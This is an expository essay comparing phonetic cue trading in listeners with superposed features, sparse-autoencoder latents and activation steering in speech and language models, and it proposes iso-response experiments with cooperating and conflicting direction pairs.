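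This redundancy resembles speech perception, where removing one cue often leaves enough others to identify a word. But it could also come from the SAE splitting one feature into several latents. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could remove a cue from the recording and check whether a particular set of latents becomes inactive.

Some latents matched individual speech sounds. The researchers labelled a latent with a sound if that sound was present in more than half of the frames where the latent was active. At least one active latent had the correct label on 92 per cent of frames for Whisper and 89 per cent for HuBERT. This test is generous because a frame usually has dozens of active latents, and only one of them needs the correct label.

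### Steering Whisper and comparing latents with EEG

Steering gives better evidence that the latents affect what the model does. Aparin and colleagues chose 100 latents that helped predict when Whisper would mistake noise for speech, then shifted their values in the opposite direction. False detections fell from 37 to 11 per cent on average. The error rate in transcribing speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 per cent, but a shift three times as strong raised it to 98 per cent.

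In a follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used a broader definition of false detection and a new set of test sounds. Steering with sparse autoencoder latents reduced the false detection rate from 73 to 14 per cent in Whisper's small version and from 87 to 27 per cent in a large one. This worked better than steering with a single direction calculated from the original activation vectors. Because the method changed many latents together, the results don't show whether any one of them keeps the same meaning in different contexts.

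The first group of researchers also compared latents with EEG recordings from 19 people listening to audiobooks, using one electrode towards the back of the top of the head. The activity of some latents was significantly related to the signal at delays between 0 and 500 milliseconds, after correction for the number of tests. Many of these latents responded mainly to particular vowels.

The correlation shows that the latents and the brain signal both follow something in the speech, but it may not be the identity of the vowel. Vowels are usually louder than consonants, so a brain response to loudness could produce a similar correlation. The electrode also combines activity from a very large number of neurons, so the correlation is weak evidence that the brain has anything corresponding to an individual latent.

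### The missing test of cue trading

A brief search found no study that measured a trading relation in wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, WavLM or Whisper. The nearest work includes a conference abstract in which Hughes considers whether listeners learn to combine a low F0 with voicing in the closure because the two occur together in the speech they hear. This co-occurrence could also help explain a trading relation in a network, but the abstract concerns the statistics of speech rather than a trained model.

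Researchers could easily run a basic test by giving a fine-tuned model a series of syllables from "ba" to "pa" at two values of F0 and measuring how far the boundary between "b" and "p" moves along VOT. As with listeners, however, a shift would not show whether the model keeps the cues separate or merges them.

The comparison of cooperating and conflicting pairs, which Best and colleagues used with listeners, would be more revealing. Suppose a change in VOT moves the activation vector by u, and a change in F0 moves it by w. If the two effects add up, the squared distances between the sounds in each pair are

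cooperating: |u|² + |w|² + 2(u·w)

conflicting: |u|² + |w|² − 2(u·w)

where u·w is the product of the two lengths and the cosine similarity. If both changes have a length of 1 and are at right angles, the sounds in either kind of pair are 1.41 apart. If the cosine similarity is 0.5, the distance is 1.73 for cooperating pairs and 1 for conflicting pairs. This is close to Kingston and colleagues' test for merged cues, except that it measures distance directly instead of inferring it from people's answers. Researchers could repeat it in every layer to find out whether cues that are separate near the input merge before the model chooses a letter.

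## Where the comparison between cues and features holds and where it fails

The parallels and contrasts between cues and features are inferred from separate research on listeners and on networks. The cited sources report only the individual findings.

### Single values and summed evidence

In both fields, a single value can be ambiguous, such as a vowel duration of 250 milliseconds or the activation of one neuron in the toy layer with three features. Other values can resolve the ambiguity, though a listener may have to wait for them.

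Adding up evidence is a second similarity. Listeners often answer roughly as if they added the evidence from each cue in log-odds, and language models can behave in a similar way. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would make various statements. The prompt first gave up to 128 examples of answers that fitted a particular persona. The researchers also steered the model towards that persona. The log-odds of an answer that fitted the persona were close to

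*c* + *km* + *gN*^*s*

where *m* is the steering strength, *N* is the number of examples and the other letters are fitted constants. The exponent *s* is below 1, so each further example counts for less. If *c* is −6, *k* is 2, *g* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, for instance, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds without steering, 16 at a strength of 1 and 4 at a strength of 2. Steering trades against examples, much as silence trades against formant onset in *say* and *stay*.

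The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average answers for steering strengths left out of the fit. The formula failed at large strengths.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested more variables at once. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active latents, removed random subsets of them and measured the effect on the model's answer. Adding up the latents' individual effects explained most of the variation. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral 7B, it typically left 2 per cent unexplained. The unexplained share rose to 12 per cent when the researchers replaced the latents' contributions with rotated ones that covered the same space. Adding up effects explained more of the variation with the original latents than with the rotated ones in all 18 combinations of model and task.

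### Labels based on clear examples

Lisker's recordings show that a clear example can mislead. An experimenter who tested only *rabid* might have concluded that voicing during the closure doesn't matter, although it changed most of the answers for *rapid*.

Researchers usually label an SAE latent by reading the texts that activate it most, then check the label by steering at one strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, tried a range of strengths. One latent in a small Gemma model seemed to represent disclaimers such as "as an AI". Steering against it at moderate strength reduced the share of answers with a disclaimer from 97 to 61 per cent. It also had an effect that nothing in the label suggested: the share of answers written as "we" rose from 6 to 100 per cent, while most of the text remained fluent.

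Such cases may be rare. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 latents in a Qwen model and found no other clear example, but this was partly because strengths large enough to change the model's style also made its text repetitive.

A feature's label can also be too narrow. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes latents that helped small models track whether a noun was singular or plural, although the texts that activated them most suggested more specific roles. The essay argues that a latent's meaning is its use in the network, which need not be the same everywhere. Phoneticians already treat cues this way when they describe vowel duration as a cue to a particular contrast in a particular position.

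### Which things occur together

One movement of the mouth or larynx often produces several cues. A short VOT, a low F0 and a low first formant tend to occur together because they all result from how a speaker says b. Superposition, by contrast, causes little interference when features seldom occur together.

Suppose that, in the earlier layer with one dimension for two on/off features, each feature is on in a share *p* of the inputs and both are on in a share *q*. The network could keep only one feature, or it could store both in opposite directions, which fails only when both are on. It could also store both in the same direction, each with a length of 0.71. Both readings are then 1 if both features are on and 0.5 if only one is.

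The table shows the average squared error when each feature is on in 1 per cent of inputs.

| Method | Error | Independent features (*q* = 0.0001) | Features usually together (*q* = 0.009) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature only | *p* | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Opposite directions | 2*q* | 0.0002 | 0.018 |
| Same direction | *p* − *q* | 0.0099 | 0.001 |

Opposite directions are best for two features if fewer than a third of the inputs that contain one also contain the other. Above a third, a shared direction is better. A shared direction would usually be better for cues to the same consonant, and opposite directions would be better for the unrelated features that superposition is supposed to pack together.

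One could reply that the comparison still holds, because features that occur together do share directions, and the overlap can help a network reconstruct them, as described earlier. Prieto and colleagues also trained small networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, where neighbours overlapped and reinforced each other. With six to ten dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove interference. The same features can therefore share directions in either way, depending on the number of dimensions available.

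With more room still, correlated features stop sharing, even in a toy network that uses superposition overall, as Elhage and colleagues found.

Correlation also makes the arrangement more predictable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares ten small networks trained from different random seeds, each with six classes in two dimensions. The angles between particular classes had an average correlation from one network to another of 0.18 when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 0.92 when correlations linked all the classes. Cues resemble the second case, because speakers' mouths work in similar ways and so produce similar combinations of cues.

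Given this reply, part of the comparison holds. Cues that merge in perception, such as a low F0 and voicing in the closure, are plausibly like correlated features that share a direction. But a researcher would probably describe such a direction as representing one broad concept. Polysemanticity became a puzzle because some neurons respond to unrelated things, such as poetry and dice, and these neurons have no parallel among the cues to a consonant.

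### Where the ambiguity comes from

Stress, the next consonant and speaking rate all affect a vowel's duration, so measuring the duration more precisely would not reveal which of them made the vowel long. But a neuron in superposition is ambiguous because training packed several features into too few dimensions, and a wider layer could give each feature its own direction.

The two cases look more alike when written as equations. If a voiced consonant multiplies a vowel's duration by 1.4 and slow speech does the same, their effects add up after taking logarithms:

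log duration = usual value + effect of voicing + effect of rate + effect of stress

A neuron's input is also a weighted sum of the features present. We can't infer the causes of the vowel's duration from the duration alone, or the features present from one neuron's value, but we often can from several measurements together. In this respect, a set of cues resembles an activation vector, and the causes of the cues resemble features.

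The solutions differ, though, because the causes of a vowel's duration are not sparse. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which mark whether something is there, from value-coding features, which track a quantity such as latitude. Superposition theory mostly concerns the first kind, and vowel duration resembles the second. Looking for the few active features in a vector would therefore work poorly for duration. Subtracting what the context predicts, as McMurray and Jongman's model does, would work better.

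### Measured cues and inferred features

A phonetician can measure voice onset time (VOT) in a recording before anyone listens to it. Researchers have no equivalent measurement for a network feature, because they find its direction with a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) or some other method, and different methods can give different directions.

Even a good method may find too many features. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, consider a layer that adds information about the previous token:

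x′ᵢ = xᵢ + Axᵢ₋₁

Here xᵢ is the vector for token *i*, and the matrix A rotates the previous token's vector into different directions. If v represents some feature of the current token, Av represents the same feature of the previous token. An SAE would probably represent them as two unrelated latents, which Wattenberg and Viégas call echo features. A probe could find Av and predict the output well, but changing the output might require a different mixture of v and Av. Their example is hypothetical, but the separate voicing directions that Choi and colleagues found for different positions in WavLM look like a real case.

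Phoneticians also have to decide what to measure. Voice onset time (VOT) became a standard measure only in 1964, and Lisker's list of 16 cues includes only properties that someone had thought to look for. But anyone can check a VOT measurement against the recording, whereas two sparse autoencoders can produce different features from the same network without either set being clearly wrong.

Network researchers can reduce the problem by choosing a direction before they test its effects. For example, they could subtract the average activation vector for sentences with singular subjects from the average for sentences with plural ones. They can then change activity along that direction by an exact amount, which nobody can do in a listener's brain.

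### Categories that people agree on

English speakers agree that b and p are separate categories because the difference distinguishes words such as *bear* and *pear*. There is no agreed list of the concepts in a language model. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* asks whether "dog" is one simple concept or a compound of all the breeds. A network might also use internal variables that correspond to nothing in its input or output, such as a counter for repeated steps.

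Combinations make it even harder to draw up a list of features. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an SAE that uses both latents and their products. The product of a latent for coffee and one for "star" corresponded to text about Starbucks. We could count Starbucks as a third feature or as a combination of two, and we can't tell from the text alone which the network uses.

However, this objection compares different levels. English speakers agree on which word someone said, not on how a listener's brain represents it, and neuroscientists have no agreed list of those representations either. English speakers also agree on when a sentence needs *is* and when it needs *are*, so an experimenter could use a model's choice between these words as phoneticians use a listener's choice between *bear* and *pear*. But the experimenter would still learn nothing from a single choice about features that don't affect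 it.

### Why trading is weak evidence in a network

Suppose a bank approves a loan if the applicant's income plus half their savings exceeds a fixed amount. Higher savings can make up for a lower income, even though income and savings are different things.

The same is true of any readout that compares a weighted sum with a threshold. Suppose a network gives a certain answer when

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ > *t*

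where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the values of two units. If both weights are positive, lowering *x*₁ by 1 and raising *x*₂ by *w*₁/*w*₂ leaves the sum unchanged. The units trade even if they respond to completely unrelated things. For small changes, almost any smooth function behaves this way too, because a small enough piece of it is nearly straight.

Trading therefore shows that two units affect the same decision, but not that they carry one feature. Best and colleagues argued similarly that trading relations alone can't show that two cues produce the same percept in a listener. But a trade is more informative in a listener, because researchers can't assume that a listener will use both cues. Some people who heard the sounds as water drips ignored the silence completely. In a network, researchers already know that each layer computes weighted sums.

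The trade between examples and steering has the same weakness. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that both change the model's belief that the persona applies, but a final layer that added two unrelated contributions would produce the same trade.

### A test with two directions

In *The iso-response method*, Gollisch and Herz (2012) recommend that neuroscientists study how a neuron combines two inputs by varying both and looking for combinations that produce the same response. If the neuron adds the inputs, these combinations lie on a straight line, no matter how its firing depends on the sum. If it adds their squares, they lie on a circle. Gollisch and Herz show that the method can distinguish two model neurons that respond identically to either input alone.

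*Coding of chromatic spatial contrast by macaque V1 neurons* explains that a threshold can make the more obvious test unreliable, which is to compare the response to both inputs with the sum of the responses to each. Suppose a neuron adds its inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. If each input is 0.8, the neuron outputs 0 for either one alone and 0.6 for both together. Because 0.6 is more than the sum of the separate responses, the inputs seem to interact, although the neuron only adds them before the threshold.

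Researchers could combine the search for equal responses with the cooperating and conflicting pairs from phonetics. Suppose a language model has to continue "The sheep by the gate" with *is* or *are*. One direction, u, tracks whether a noun is plural, and another, v, whether the text mentions a group. The experimenter adds *a* units of u and *b* units of v to the activation vector:

h′ = h + *a*u + *b*v

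The score is the log-odds of *are* against *is*. Suppose the experimenter tries many combinations and finds that

score = 2*a* + *b* − 4

The model is then equally likely to choose either word when (*a*, *b*) is (2, 0), (1, 2) or (0, 4). These points lie on a straight line, and one unit of u makes up for two units of v.

To produce this result, later layers might combine u and v into one variable, 2*a* + *b*, and use only that, or they might keep two variables, 2*a* and *b*, which the output adds. The table compares pairs of settings that differ by one unit of u and two units of v, and it lists the distances between the values of these later variables.

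| Settings | Scores | Distance if merged | Distance if separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating: (0.5, 1) and (1.5, 3) | −2 and 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Conflicting: (0.5, 3) and (1.5, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 | 2.8 |

The distances between settings in the later layers show whether the variables have merged or are separate, which the scores can't show. The distance between the two conflicting settings is zero if the variables have merged, and as large as the distance between the cooperating settings if they are separate.

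The experimenter should measure distances between the outputs of individual later layers, before the model adds them to its running total. Most language models add each layer's output to its input, so a vector added early on persists to the end even if no layer uses it. The directions u and v should also be at right angles, because directions that overlap at the start would bring conflicting settings closer together.

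The choice between *it* and *they* provides another check. If this choice and the choice between *is* and *are* both depend on a single merged variable for number, two settings with the same score for *are* should also have the same score for *they*.

### What each outcome would mean

If the line is straight and the conflicting settings stay apart, u and v are probably separate features that support the same answer. If the settings converge, u and v are interchangeable in the later layers. Testing each layer would show where they merge, but convergence doesn't prove that they were one feature to begin with.

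A curved line could mean that the effect of one direction depends on the other. Suppose the score is 2*a* + *b* + *ab* − 4. The line still passes through (2, 0) and (0, 4), but when *a* is 1, *b* only has to be 1, instead of 2 without the *ab* term. A line can also curve without this dependence, as with the sum of squares. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, the boundary is curved when plotted against the number of examples, although the two effects add. To tell the cases apart, the experimenter could raise *a* from 0 to 1 at several values of *b*. The score changes by the same amount each time in the additive cases, but by 2 + *b* in the example with *ab*.

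Repeating the test in other sentences would show whether the directions keep their roles. The table lists three possible results, starting from a score of 2*a* + *b* − 4.

| Score in the new sentence | Change | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 2*a* + *b* − 6 | The line moves but keeps its slope | The context adds evidence for *is* |
| 2*a* + 0.5*b* − 4 | The slope changes | The context reduces the weight of v |
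| 2*a* − *b* − 4 | The slope reverses | v now counts towards *is* |

The first result is ambiguous because correcting the inputs for context has the same effect on the answers as moving the boundary. The third result could occur in a sentence about a flock, since American English usually treats *flock* as singular. The direction v would then be a stable variable with different uses, like vowel duration.

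But a reversal alone would not establish this. If v were the sum of two unrelated features, each could matter in a different sentence, and v would seem to change its role. The experimenter would need to try to split v into two directions, one responsible for each effect. If both effects still occur when only one direction changes, a single variable with two uses is more likely.

### Controls

Testing random pairs of directions shows how easily the result could arise by chance. Almost any two directions trade over small distances, so random pairs should often give straight lines too. The important comparison is therefore between how often conflicting settings converge in later layers for random pairs and how often they do for the pairs being studied.

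In Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's experiments, though, random directions reduced the variety of words in a Qwen model's output by about a third. Suppressing three latents together sometimes caused a more specific failure, in which the model kept the outline of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. This happened in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 with random directions that disturbed the activations by a similar amount. It happened in none of the 360 texts with other sets of three latents, which makes it less likely that disturbing any three meaningful directions would have been enough to cause it.

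The settings also have to stay within the model's normal range. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares ordinary steering with two controls. One limits the steering to the size of the difference in activations between two real prompts. The other copies the model's own activation from one prompt into the other. If u and v affect the choice of verb only at strengths beyond the normal range, the test shows little about how the model normally makes that choice.

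Common checks can miss a breakdown. At one steering strength, a standard test for repetitive or very short text flagged none of the Qwen model's 96 answers, but only 12 were free of repeated phrases and had a normal variety of words. Similarly, the ratio between the probabilities of *is* and *are* could look sensible even if both words had become very unlikely, so the experimenter should also check that the model still gives them most of the probability.

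*Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition* (Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel, 2022) compares people and networks on speech distorted in many ways and to different degrees. Their patterns of errors were similar on shuffled, reversed, stretched or compressed speech. They differed more when silence or noise replaced parts of the sound, and in some conditions people recovered while none of the networks did. A network that trades cues as listeners do in ordinary syllables might therefore not do so in extreme ones.

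Self-repair is another possible confound. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports an experiment that removed attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, from GPT-2 Small. Removing a group of main and backup heads together lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 1.30, almost twice the 0.67 expected from adding their separate effects. For random groups of the same size, the joint effect was close to the sum. Backups can therefore make two components appear to interact when one only compensates for the loss of the other. The experimenter could check for this by holding the other components at their original values while changing *a* and *b*.

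If the directions come from an SAE, the experimenter should repeat the test with an SAE trained from another seed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes a standard for image models. The researchers remove a latent, then remove its closest match in the second SAE. The match passes if the two effects differ by no more than half the size of the first effect.

### Existing experiments

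Several studies of neural networks have used parts of this design. Ma and colleagues come closest to a full factorial test, in which researchers try every combination of settings. With 16 latents there are 65,536 combinations, so they sampled 384 for each prompt. They used 256 to estimate the latents' effects and the rest to check the predictions from those estimates.

Including the effects of pairs improved the predicted ranking of the combinations in all 18 settings, but the average rank correlation rose only from 0.978 to 0.996 because the sum of individual effects already predicted the ranking well. Pairs mattered more in a test that steered several latents at once on exam questions, where the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.78. Ma and colleagues also proved that their measure of interaction is zero whenever the rest of the network acts as a weighted sum plus a constant. We would therefore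 expect a low value both from merged features and from separate features that contribute to the same answer.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) tests all seven ways of removing one, two or three latents from a group of three, in a model trained on data from biological cells rather than text. In earlier work on the same model, removing two latents from the same biological pathway always had less effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The shortfall was greater for groups of three. The latents could be redundant, as the title suggests, but a floor effect could produce the same result. If removing one latent already reduces a later one to zero, removing another can't reduce it any further.

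Both studies only switched latents on or off, so they couldn't measure how much of one latent makes up for a given amount of another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen varied the strength, but in their main joint test they changed three latents by the same amount. Bigelow and colleagues varied two things independently and found which combinations gave equal output, but one was the number of examples in the prompt. None of these studies compared cooperating and conflicting pairs.

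Ma and colleagues' experiment could provide a rough version of that comparison. It removed so many combinations of latents that some quite different combinations must leave the model with almost the same preference between two answers. Researchers could check whether the probabilities of all other possible next tokens also match across those combinations.
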